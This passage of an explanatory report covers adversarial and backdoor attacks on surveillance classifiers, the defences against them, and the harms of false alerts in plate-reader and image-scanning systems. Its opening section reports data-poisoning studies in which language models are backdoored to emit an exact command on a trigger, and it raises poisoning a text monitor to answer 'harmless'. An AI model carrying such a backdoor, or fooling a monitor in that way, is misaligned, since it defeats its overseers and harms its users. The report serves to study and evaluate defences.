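With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived in the 4-billion-weight model. It fired on 92.7 per cent of prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests, and on 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker had to insert. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. Without the trigger, the model almost never produced the command, and its scores on ordinary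 tests were about the same as a clean model's.

Smaller doses were tested only with the rare string, with one training run per dose. At 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor fired on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent at the full dose. The 92.7 per cent figure is for the other trigger, so it is not comparable.

| Study | Poisoned text, in tokens | Share of training text | Hidden behaviour | Further training before the test | Result |
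|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 2025 | 420,000 (250 documents) | 0.00016% in the largest model | Gibberish | None | Worked at every size |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | About 1 million | 0.001% | Gibberish | Two stages | Survived |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | About 500,000 (2,500 documents) | 0.0005% | An exact command | Three stages | 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | About 100 million | 0.1% | An exact command | Three stages | 20% of prompts |

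Hu and colleagues used nearly the same amount of poisoned text as Souly and colleagues, spread over ten times as many documents, but got a far weaker effect. The difference must come mostly from something other than the amount of poison. Souly and colleagues' model only had to produce gibberish, which is easy to learn, and any gibberish counted. Hu and colleagues' agent had to produce a specific command after three more stages of training. The 2024 result suggests that further training is only part of the explanation, since the gibberish backdoor survived two stages at a fairly similar dose.

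Both October studies found that a tiny share of poisoned text can have a lasting effect, and that larger models are no safer. Larger models were more vulnerable in the 2026 tests, where the success rate with the natural trigger at the full dose rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 in the middle one and 92.7 in the largest. But Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they did not test whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters. Their results at the lowest doses are also too noisy to show a trend, because a dose 20 times the size of the 2,500-document one produced a success rate of only 0.8 per cent.

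So 250 documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor, but there is no good evidence that they can make a finished model do something precise. Poisoning a text monitor might be an intermediate case. If the monitor produced gibberish, the message would have no verdict, and a careful operator would notice. An attacker would prefer the answer "harmless", which is more specific than gibberish but much shorter than a computer command. None of the three studies tested this.

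### Backdoors in products

Researchers planted all the backdoors described here in laboratory experiments on models they controlled, and the results do not indicate how many surveillance products contain a backdoor. The real sabotage at the Transportation Security Administration and Siemens involved ordinary software, so it shows that insiders plant logic bombs but not that anyone has planted one in a surveillance model.

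A lack of known incidents would not be very reassuring either, because a successful backdoor passes a buyer's usual tests. The National Physical Laboratory's 401 recruits could have walked past a backdoored system without activating the backdoor, unless one of them wore the glasses that trigger it.

Finding a working trigger wouldn't prove sabotage. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) trained 50 face recognisers with backdoors triggered by accessories such as hats, sunglasses and false moustaches. The models misidentified 99 per cent of faces with the trigger and correctly identified 98 per cent without it. Some also responded to accessories the researchers had never used as triggers.

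When the team searched ten clean models in the same way, it found an apparent trigger in half of them. In each case, an accessory made the model identify more than 80 per cent of faces as one particular person. The search could place accessories of various sizes anywhere on the picture, so some may have covered the face. Others may have become triggers by accident during training. To show that somebody planted a trigger, an investigator would need further evidence, such as the mislabelled photographs or a component that differs from its original.

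## Which defences work, and against what?

Like the classifier it protects, a defence can produce false negatives, by missing an attack, and false positives, by treating a harmless input as an attack. Most published defences also work only against the kind of attack they were designed for. A method that resists invisible changes to a file may not stop an attack that uses patterned glasses, and defences against either won't help if somebody planted a trigger in the model before the operator bought it.

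### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average cost J(θ, x, y) low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the cost low even after an attacker has altered every picture in the worst way allowed. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, give the general form, which for small changes to every pixel is

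min over θ of E [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no value in δ exceeds ε.

The attacker alters each picture to maximise the network's loss (the inner problem), and the developer chooses weights that minimise that maximum (the outer problem). Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. They attack each batch of pictures, then adjust the weights to classify the attacked versions correctly. With seven attack steps per picture, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

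*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and ImageNet, which has 1,000.

| Collection | Largest change, in brightness steps | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
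| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

An attack of three steps was enough to cut DINOv2's accuracy to zero, so 62 per cent at four steps is a real gain. The price is more mistakes when nobody is attacking. On ImageNet, the error rate is 21 per cent instead of 9. Part of that gap comes from comparing different designs, but Bunzel found that the 30 ImageNet models also did 8.5 points worse on average than ordinary models of the same design. (The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.)

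Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Wu and colleagues tried it on a face recogniser for ten people, then attacked the system with patterned spectacle frames that covered 6.5 per cent of the picture. The most robust version identified fewer than 40 per cent of the faces correctly under a strong attack, and fewer than 70 per cent with no attack. The same models were much more accurate against the small changes across the whole picture that they had been trained on.

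The team then trained models against a rectangle that an attacker could place anywhere and fill with any pattern. These models were much more robust to the glasses and to stickers on stop signs, although neither is a rectangle. However, the researchers added all the glasses and stickers digitally, and training against a rectangle that covers a small part of a face prepares a model poorly for a printed shirt, trousers and hat.

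### A guarantee for small changes

However well a model does in these tests, someone may find a better attack next year. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The operator adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier f on each copy, and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the category c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η is the noise.

The noise follows a bell curve of width σ, with a separate draw for every value in the picture. Suppose the leading category wins a share pA of the votes and the runner-up a share pB. The winner stays the same under any change to the picture shorter than

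R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left.

The guarantee works because the clouds of noisy copies around the original picture and a slightly altered one overlap so much that the votes can shift only a little. If σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. A change of length 0.2 can't push the winner's share below 68 per cent. At 0.32 the share could fall to half, so the guarantee no longer holds.

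A radius of 0.32 is very small. A change of that length, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each value by about a fifth of one brightness step. An attack that moves every value by three steps has a length of about 4.6. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a length of √(7,500 × 0.25), or about 43. This is 135 times the radius, so the guarantee does not cover it. A larger σ extends the radius, but the noise then starts to obscure the picture.

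A smoothed classifier may resist some attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues tested this using 1,000 noisy copies of each picture. Under strong sticker attacks, the classifier got slightly more than 60 per cent of 40 stop signs right. Against the patterned glasses, its accuracy was below 20 per cent even under fairly weak attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

### A guarantee for patches

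Patches need a different kind of proof, which assumes a limit on the area an attacker can alter but not on how much they alter it. The best-known method, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the picture and checks whether the answer changes. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to pictures of road signs measuring 32 by 32 pixels. It assumed a square patch of 5 by 5 pixels, or 2.4 per cent of the picture, and used 36 overlapping masks of 9 by 9 pixels, so that at least one mask covers the patch completely wherever it is.

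The program first classifies the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they don't, it takes each mask that produced a minority answer and reclassifies the picture with that mask plus each of the others in turn. If a minority answer stays the same with every added mask, the program returns it. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

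To certify a picture, a tester takes the clean version and checks every single mask and every pair, 666 combinations in all. If the classifier gives the correct answer every time, no patch of the assumed size can change the result. To see why, call the mask that covers the attacker's patch M. With M in place the patch is invisible, so the classifier gives the correct answer with M alone and with M plus any other mask. There are then three possibilities:

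- All 36 answers agree. They must be correct, because M's answer is one of them.
- The majority is wrong. M disagrees with it, survives every additional mask and wins.
- The majority is right. Any mask with a wrong answer fails its check as soon as the program adds M to it.

The classifier must still recognise the object with large parts of it missing. On road signs, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7 per cent of pictures with a small network and 4.8 per cent with a larger one, because a single mask can hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. Training the networks on masked pictures raised these figures to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent. ImageNet's photographs suit the method better. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CertMask* that PatchCleanser certified 62.1 per cent of them against a patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. It classified 83.9 per cent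 of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 84.8 per cent for the same model without the defence.

Lyu and colleagues claim 75.5 per cent for their method, which uses one mask at a time and is meant to be faster. Their theorems prove that six masks will cover any patch, but not that the correct answer will win the vote. The voting rule accepts an answer that gets exactly six votes and otherwise takes the majority answer, which seems to leave a gap. If a seventh mask also happens to produce the correct answer while most of the others produce the wrong one, the wrong answer wins. The higher figure is therefore not yet as well supported as PatchCleanser's.

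A certified accuracy of 60 per cent is also less informative about a live camera than it seems. The tester starts from a clean picture with a known label, whereas an operator has only the picture that arrived, which may or may not be patched. *MRCert* (2026) uses a stricter measure that also requires a proof for the patched picture itself.

The size limit is the main problem for surveillance. A certificate for 2 per cent of the picture could be enough for a sticker, but the spectacle frames took up 6.5 per cent, and a patterned outfit can cover most of the wearer's body. The method would also be hard to run on live video because it needs up to 666 classifications per picture.

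### Finding the patch and removing it

Other defences look for the patch and blank it out before the detector processes the picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of these on 11 detectors and a large set of patches meant to hide people. It measured the results by average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it draws false boxes. The detectors averaged 30.7 without a defence and 76.5 with the best one, NutNet, which takes about 70 milliseconds per picture. Another, PAD, scored 76.1 but takes about 30 seconds.

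These defences depend heavily on the patches they were trained on. One defence, SAC, scored 4.2 against an unfamiliar design. It scored 71.3 after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their wider collection, which still did not include that design. Another, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 in the same test. The defences also added little against patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a picture of a dog, though those patches did less damage even without a defence.

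The team also printed 30 patches and filmed them with a phone from up to 9 metres away. The defences did worst when the patch faced the camera, which helps someone wearing it on a T-shirt. PAD did worse than several other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. This is a serious fault in a system meant to detect people, because it can hide someone who is wearing nothing unusual.

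In a smaller test, two certified defences scored between 68 and 71, while PAD and NutNet stayed above 80. That comparison favours PAD and NutNet because the attacker had not designed the patches to beat them. When the researchers designed attacks against each defence, they got past many, and SAC was among the easiest to beat.

### Checks that use the rest of the system

A surveillance system can use more evidence than one model's output for a single frame. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest checking whether a person's track breaks or changes identity suspiciously, and whether visible and thermal cameras give conflicting results. They report no measured results for these checks, so the checks' value has to be judged mostly by what an attacker would need to do to evade them.

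Software can catch a gap in detection by looking for a person who vanishes in the middle of an empty pavement, or an object that appears without having entered the scene. The attacker then has to stay hidden in every frame. The full outfit that Zhou and colleagues designed did so in 19 of 48 clips, even though the detector missed it in only 86 per cent of frames. If the 180 frames in a clip had been independent, the outfit would almost never have stayed hidden for a whole clip, but neighbouring frames look alike, so a detector that fails on one will often fail on the next. More frames from the same camera therefore help less than independent frames would, and a second camera at another angle should help more. The software can also catch an identity switch by comparing people's clothes before and after they cross, so an attacker would need two people who look alike.

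A system can raise an alarm when a thermal camera finds a warm human shape where the visible-light detector finds nobody. This check should catch someone wearing an ordinary printed adversarial shirt. To evade it, the attacker needs something like Long and colleagues' heated T-shirt, which has to fool both cameras at once and from the angles at which they are mounted. But the two cameras' results will also differ for harmless reasons. For example, ordinary window glass blocks most of the heat radiation that thermal cameras detect, so a person behind it may appear only on the visible-light camera. Thermal cameras don't help against an attack on an uploaded file.

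An operator can also run several models of different designs and respond if any of them detects a person. The attacker needs one pattern that evades them all, which Swearingen was still looking for after 31 million tests. However, models often share weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues' outfit evaded YOLOv3 in 86 per cent of frames and the very different Deformable DETR in 63 per cent. If both models had processed the same frames, both would have missed the wearer in between 49 and 63 per cent of them. The extra models also add false alarms. Three models that each wrongly flag one harmless input in 1,000 could together flag up to three in 1,000.

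Each of these checks can end in a disagreement, so the operator needs a rule for handling disagreements as well as missing verdicts. If the system silently accepts the fooled model's output, the check provides no protection.

### Looking for planted triggers

None of the defences described so far is meant for a backdoor. A buyer who suspects one can try to reconstruct its trigger. Raj and colleagues do this in two steps. For each name the recogniser can give, their program first calculates a compact change that makes the recogniser more likely to give that name to any face. The result is a coloured smudge that nobody could wear. The program then compares the smudge with a catalogue of real accessories, finds the best size and position for each, and tests which ones cause the model to misidentify a face.

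They tested the program on their 50 backdoored recognisers, using a catalogue of 50 accessories similar but not identical to the real triggers. The program named the right type and colour of accessory within five guesses 74 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a brute-force search that tried every object in many positions. When they added 101 unrelated objects to the catalogue, the rates fell to 68 per cent for the program and 38 per cent for brute force. When the trigger was a combination of two objects, such as a hat and a bow tie, the program succeeded in two of ten cases and brute force in none.

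Identifying a trigger is easier than deciding whether a model has one. The team reports that the method caught 94 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 50 per cent of clean ones, but it tested only ten of each, and a single test of ten models can't produce a figure of 94 per cent. If one model in 100 on the market had a backdoor, only about one in 54 flagged models would have one at those rates. The method also needs a fixed list of names to search and a catalogue that contains something like the trigger. It would not find the backdoor of Zehavi and colleagues, whose trigger is a particular person's face.

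Wahida and colleagues look for the trigger in the pictures instead of the model. Their method, TrueBiometric, uses five commercial models that can describe images to check each picture for anything suspicious, such as stickers, unnatural make-up or glasses that look digitally inserted. It treats a picture as poisoned if at least three of the models flag it. In three sets of 100 pictures, it caught all 37 poisoned ones and wrongly flagged eight of the 263 clean ones.

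The vote made up for some bad individual results. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the five models, missed every poisoned picture in the CIFAR-10 set. But GPT-4.1 alone would have done better than the vote, because it also caught all 37 and wrongly flagged only two clean pictures. The argument for voting is that an operator can't always know in advance which model will be best. Real sunglasses would be a harder test because they don't look digitally inserted.

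The repair step is much less convincing. TrueBiometric adds noise to a flagged picture until a classifier gives the correct name, and the paper reports that this always worked. But the method needs the correct name in advance. That may be possible when cleaning a labelled training set, whereas at a door or on a street, the name is what the system is supposed to find. The step also needs a classifier trained only on clean pictures, and an operator who has one could use it in place of the backdoored model. The changes also aren't always small. In one collection of faces, the most altered value in a picture moved by a third of the full brightness range on average.

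Wahida and colleagues also summarise some older defences. STRIP randomly alters an input and measures how much the model's answers vary, since a backdoor trigger tends to keep them the same. It detects poisoned inputs but doesn't repair them. RAB gives a mathematical guarantee against some backdoors, but developers must train many models to get it, and accuracy drops by 6 to 16 per cent.

### Checking where data and components came from

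Provenance checks don't require the operator to recognise a trigger. The operator records who supplied each model, dataset and update, and stores a cryptographic hash of every file. Comparing that hash with the original publisher's will expose an altered copy.

It won't expose a dishonest publisher, or a doctored model that its maker openly offers as an improved version. In those cases, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same pictures and look at every answer that changed. The 2017 logic bomb altered the results for about 19 of 585 other patients, few enough for a person to examine. But a legitimate update also changes some answers, and the comparison won't reveal tampering if the test pictures don't include the trigger or anything it affects.

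Spot checks of training data catch little. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned pictures among 600,000 for their attack. An inspector who examined 1,000 pictures at random would have about an 8 per cent chance of seeing even one of them, and might not recognise it. Records of who supplied and labelled each batch are more useful after something goes wrong, because the operator can remove everything from the source at fault and retrain. They offer much less protection when a developer has collected text from millions of web pages whose authors nobody has checked.

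### Hardening perceptual hashes

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, which protects image scanners against people who alter a listed picture until its hash no longer matches. DualShield works with existing hashes and doesn't require retraining.

Before a picture is published, DualShield changes it slightly so that later copies will match it more reliably. When someone uploads a picture, DualShield adds random noise to both the upload and the reference and compares their hashes. It repeats this many times and takes the majority result. This is randomised smoothing applied to a pair of pictures. The only possible answers are "match" and "no match", so pB is 1 − pA and the formula for the radius becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

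The researchers tested eight hashes, including NeuralHash, on 300 image pairs per attack setting. The table gives the average share of attacks that evaded a match.

| Defence | White-box attacks that succeeded | Black-box attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing and alteration before publication | 11.8% | 1.3% |

The white-box average covers success rates that rose steeply with attack size, from 0.09 per cent at the smallest of three sizes to 30.8 per cent at the largest, where the damage to the picture was much more visible. For NeuralHash, white-box success fell from 100 to 20.6 per cent.

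One of the eight hashes, C-PDQ, should hardly count, because it matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, with or without DualShield, which made evasion impossible. Excluding it would raise the average white-box success rate under full protection from 11.8 to 13.5 per cent.

DualShield made a hash called SSCD much worse at catching ordinary edited copies. The share it missed rose from 0.5 to 23.6 per cent, mainly because of cropping and rotation. For NeuralHash, the share rose from zero to 7.7 per cent. An operator who installed DualShield to stop skilled attackers could therefore let through more people who had only cropped a picture, and these people probably far outnumber skilled attackers.

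DualShield's certified radius was about 0.3 for all eight hashes because of how it is calculated. The program uses 5,000 noisy comparisons, and even if all of them match, it can prove a radius of at most 0.2993. Seven hashes averaged exactly that maximum. The smallest attacks in the test had a length of about 40, more than a hundred times the certified radius, so the evidence that DualShield resists realistic attacks comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

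DualShield would help a scanner for child abuse images less than these averages suggest. A platform can alter a customer's photograph before publishing it, but copies of an abuse image are usually already circulating by the time a child protection organisation receives it. That leaves only the smoothing, which hardly reduced black-box evasion. Smoothing with 100 noisy copies per picture would also require a system that scans 4.5 billion pictures a day to calculate 450 billion hashes daily.

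Sun and colleagues did not design DualShield against forced collisions, so it doesn't protect someone who receives a harmless picture whose hash matches one on the list. It also doesn't deal with planted entries, so operators still need to audit the hash list.

### Why so many defences failed

Researchers often test a new defence with an old attack and conclude that the model is robust when the attack fails. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a retest of more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, found most to be over 10 percentage points less robust than their designers had reported.

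A common reason defences fail is that they hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has nothing to follow. But the classifier is as fragile as before. The attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, build the attack on a similar model, or search by trial and error. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average over many draws.

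JPEG compression failed similarly on DINOv2. It helped against a plain attack but hardly at all once the attackers averaged over transformed copies.

The same doubt applies to some newer results. Zheng and colleagues say PAD resists adaptive attacks partly because the model inside it is complex, which makes the gradient hard to use, but someone may find a way round that. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who knows about DualShield, but they don't list averaging over its noise among their attack settings. Saxena and colleagues report that their retrained defence classified 85.7 per cent of patched road signs correctly, but they had designed the patches to fool the undefended network. Their certified figure of 60.0 per cent is the only one that holds against every patch of the assumed size.

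A fair test therefore starts with an adaptive attack by someone with a serious incentive to break the defence. It should also include a method that doesn't need gradients, in case the defence hides them, and attacks that the developers did not train on, because a real attacker won't stick to the benchmark.

Tests of a defence for cameras need several cameras, distances, angles and kinds of light, as well as a plain garment as a control. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that many apparent improvements disappear when the camera or the scale changes, and even Zheng and colleagues' unusually broad study used a single phone for its physical test.

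Testers also have to report how many harmless inputs a defence would wrongly flag at the scale of the real system. Flagging eight of 263 clean pictures seems tolerable for a training set that somebody can check by hand. At that rate, the more than three million faces that the Metropolitan Police scanned in a year would produce about 90,000 false warnings, compared with the ten false matches that their system raised.

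The table shows how the defences compare. A dash means that a defence isn't meant for that type of attack.

| Defence | Small changes to a file | Printed patterns | Planted triggers | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Partly | Weak, unless trained on similar patterns | – | More errors on ordinary pictures |
| Randomised smoothing | Guaranteed, but only for tiny changes | No guarantee; mixed results | – | Hundreds or thousands of runs per picture |
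| Two-mask certificate | – | Guaranteed for one small patch on some pictures | – | Up to 666 runs per picture; no use against whole outfits |
| Patch removal | – | Good against familiar patches | – | Adaptive attacks; may remove real people |
| Consistency over time | – | Plausible, not measured | – | Neighbouring frames fail together |
| Visible and thermal cameras | – | Plausible against ordinary ink | – | Heated clothing; harmless disagreements |
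| Several unlike models | Partly, because attacks transfer | Partly, because attacks transfer | Helps if only one model has the trigger | More false alarms |
| Trigger search | – | – | Often names a single accessory | Flagged half of clean models |
| Screening pictures for triggers | – | – | Good in small tests | False warnings; real accessories untested |
| Provenance checks | – | – | Exposes altered copies | Dishonest suppliers; data from the open web |
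| DualShield | Good against hash evasion, not meant for collisions | – | – | Misses more cropped and rotated copies |

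## What do these weaknesses mean for monitoring whole populations?

Most tests of attacks and defences use a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, a large share of which are attacks. But nearly everyone observed by a system that watches a whole city is of no interest to its operators, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones, and a successful evasion barely changes the totals.

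### A million faces a day

Suppose cameras scan a million faces a day, and 10 of them belong to wanted people. The system finds nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Now suppose six of those nine learn to evade it.

| | Nobody evades | Six people evade |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people found | 9 | 3 |
| Wanted people missed | 1 | 7 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
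| Total errors | about 1,001 | about 1,007 |
| Accuracy | 99.8999% | 99.8993% |
| Alarms that are right | 1 in 112 | 1 in 334 |

Accuracy, the share of all faces that the system handles correctly, barely changes, even though the system now misses seven of the ten people it is meant to find. Accuracy is a poor measure here. Switching the cameras off would raise it to 99.999 per cent, because the only errors would be the ten people missed each day.

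If p is the share of passers-by who are wanted, r the share of those the system finds, and f the false positive rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, f affects the odds much more than r does. Finding all ten wanted people instead of nine would improve the odds only from 1 in 112 to 1 in 101, whereas halving the false positive rate would improve them to 1 in 57. An operator with too many false alarms therefore has a strong reason to raise the threshold, which makes evasion easier.

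The Metropolitan Police do far better than this example, with ten false alerts among more than three million faces, or about three per million. Listed people were also much more common, with a correct alert for roughly every 1,500 faces. If the imaginary system raised only three false alarms a day, evasion would cut its daily alerts from 12 to six. Officers might notice the drop, but they couldn't tell whether wanted people were evading the cameras or had stayed at home. Sending staff past the cameras wouldn't tell them either, unless the staff also tried to evade recognition.

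Few people will paint their faces for everyday errands, so evasion mostly helps those with the most to lose from being identified. Abelson and colleagues similarly argue that client-side scanning makes law-abiding users less secure, while knowledgeable adversaries can evade it. But plenty of wanted people are neither knowledgeable nor careful, and the Metropolitan Police's cameras still produced more than 2,000 correct alerts in a year. Even so, the terrorists or organised gangs that a government might cite to justify scanning everyone are the people most likely to prepare for the cameras.

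### Right 93 per cent of the time, wrong in 71 per cent of alerts

The same arithmetic applies to real plate readers. Flock says its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates, according to *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents residents in lawsuits against two cities' camera networks. Over two years, Flock sent police in Roseville, California, 1,427 alerts about cars that were supposedly stolen or used in a felony. The camera had misread the plate in 71 per cent of them.

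Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* turned this into a claim that Roseville's cameras read only 29 per cent of plates correctly. The claim confuses the accuracy of alerts with the accuracy of plate readings. An invented example shows how a plate reader could be right 93 per cent of the time and still produce mostly false alerts.

Suppose a million plates pass a plate reader, and 30 of them are on the hot list, the list of plates that police want to find. The reader misreads 70,000 plates. If one in 1,000 of those misreadings matches a listed plate, the system produces 70 false alerts. It also reads about 28 of the 30 listed plates correctly, so 70 of the 98 alerts, or 71 per cent, are false.

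The share will vary with the length of the list and the number of listed cars on the road. Jalopnik also mentions a Los Angeles police audit in which 32 per cent of stolen-car alerts were false.

### Drivers held at gunpoint

The Institute for Justice searched news reports and court records and found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which fixed plate readers had led American police to innocent people. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns at someone before they realised the mistake. The institute has since extended its list to 36 entries, including the Roseville figure.

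In Toledo, Ohio, a camera read a 7 on a license plate as a 2. Officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. In Española, New Mexico, a camera read a 2 as a 7 and officers handcuffed a 12-year-old, according to a lawsuit that CBS News describes.

Some of the longest detentions began when police found a car that resembled the one they wanted. Police in San Diego were searching for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and found a different one, which had been five miles away at the time. One passenger spent nearly a month in jail. In Volusia County, Florida, a driver spent 13 days in jail after police mistook the driver's car for one at the scene of a fatal accident.

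Machine errors account for only about a third of the mistakes in the 27 cases. In the rest, officers entered the wrong information or misunderstood what the system showed them. A faulty database entry can do as much damage as a misread plate. FOX 13 News Utah's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026) describes a Milwaukee woman who lost two jobs because of the stop. A classifier that resisted every attack would therefore have prevented only a minority of the documented harm.

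The true number of cases is probably higher, because nobody keeps a national record. The institute found only one place that regularly published its errors, Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops that followed a Flock alert. Oak Park cancelled its contract in August 2025. But 27 cases is a tiny number compared with the 20 billion plates that Flock says it reads each month. Wrongful stops per alert would be a fairer measure, but most police forces don't publish the records needed to calculate it.

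A misreading can lead to an armed stop when officers trust the alert too much. In San Francisco in 2009, several officers ordered Denise Green out of her car at gunpoint and handcuffed her because a licence plate reader had misread a 3 as a 7. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, they took about 20 minutes to realise the error because none of them had checked the alert first.

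Officers could also trust the alarms too little. If 111 of every 112 are false, officers may become slower to check them and dismiss the one that is correct. The documented cases mostly show misplaced trust, perhaps because ignored alarms rarely lead to lawsuits.

### One wrong entry, many police forces

The Los Angeles police had a report of stolen New Jersey plates numbered 34 03 DTM, but somebody recorded the number as "34 DTM", without the small digits in the middle. Schneier quotes a motoring writer who was driving a Range Rover in Minnesota with the plate 34 10 DTM. Flock's cameras matched that plate to the incomplete entry, and police tracked the car for days before detaining the writer.

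An officer told the writer that police were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week. All belonged to the manufacturer's press fleet. Any police force that used Flock could have received the same alert, and the alerts would stop only when Los Angeles corrected its entry. Police in Nebraska stopped another motoring journalist in a Range Rover test car that month. A Flock representative said the system had correctly found the characters it was given.

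That was a database error, but a weakness in a shared model could spread in the same way. Flock says that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology (Anderson, 2026, *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*). Suppose a car wrap defeats each camera 60 per cent of the time, and a driver passes ten cameras. If the failures are independent, the car evades all ten about 0.6 per cent of the time. If the cameras run the same model and all fail on the same features, the figure could approach 60 per cent.

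A backdoor in an update could likewise reach every customer at once. One advantage of having a single supplier is that a repair could reach them all just as quickly, but somebody has to discover the flaw first.

### What attackers could add

No entry in the Institute for Justice's list describes a deliberate attempt to fool a camera, so the claim that adversarial plates would cause more wrongful stops is a projection.

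A driver who wants to avoid attention wouldn't choose a false plate number from the hot list. The greater danger to other people would come later, when investigators searched for cars near a crime and found the number of someone who had been at home. The arrests in San Diego and Florida show how much trouble a wrong match can cause.

Attackers have already caused image scanning to produce many false accusations without using adversarial examples. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) describes a 2024 example from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, in which hijackers took over people's social media accounts and used them to post child sexual abuse material. The platforms' software flagged the posts, and prosecutors had to read each referral before they could drop it. Prosecutors declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people named had done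 nothing wrong.

A perfect classifier would have flagged the same pictures, because they were real abuse material. The mistake was about who had posted them. Thirteen prosecutors do this work, and in 2025 they completed about 14,800 investigations, so they had little time to spare. Forced collisions could add more referrals without the attacker needing to break into anyone's account.

### Pictures that nobody has catalogued

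Wilde argues that the debate about scanning messages confuses two problems. The first is the false alarms that result from a low base rate, since wanted material is much rarer among all users than among suspects. Better software, higher thresholds and more reviewers can all reduce these false alarms. The second is whether anyone can measure the error rate, which depends on what the scanner looks for. Testers can check a scanner for known pictures against the list of those pictures, but they have no such list for pictures that nobody has identified.

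Researchers at the North Rhine-Westphalia prosecutors' cybercrime unit tested classifiers on material that police had already seized and found false positive rates of 5 to 7 per cent. The false positives included pictures of flowers. At 5 per cent, a million harmless pictures would produce 50,000 false alarms. But the researchers had tuned the classifiers to miss as little as possible, and a company that scanned everyone would presumably choose a stricter threshold and accept more misses.

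Developers can test a scanner for new material by training its classifier on older pictures and running it on ones that police found later, and reviewers can count how many flagged pictures turn out to be harmless. Wilde's conclusion that nobody can establish such a scanner's accuracy in advance, even in principle, therefore seems too strong. But these tests can't measure how many pictures the scanner misses among those that police never find. If offenders start altering pictures to evade the scanner, past results will predict its accuracy even less well.

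Child protection groups reply that every detection method makes mistakes. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* compares scanning with radar guns and airport security, where operators use safeguards to handle false positives instead of abandoning the technology. It adds that critics made the same objection to PhotoDNA, a widely used perceptual hash, and that the predicted "false positive apocalypse" never came. This is a good argument for matching known pictures, where Apple found three false matches in 100 million pictures. The argument is much weaker for classifiers that detect new pictures, because their error rates are much higher.

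According to Breyer in *‘Danger to Democracy’*, more than 500 scientists wrote in a September 2025 letter that "all known algorithms are fundamentally susceptible to evasion".

### Self-defence or obstruction?

Activists tried to confuse surveillance software with e-mail long before people wore patterned shirts for the same purpose. On Jam Echelon Day in October 1999, they asked people to fill their e-mails with suspicious words, hoping to overload Echelon, an eavesdropping network that the United States ran with four allies. There is no public evidence that it worked.

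The idea was to create false alarms rather than avoid detection. In the million-face example, 1,000 protesters who each set off one false alarm would lower the share of correct alarms from 1 in 112 to 1 in 223. That would make the system less useful against everybody, including the ten wanted people, whereas a patterned coat hides only its wearer.

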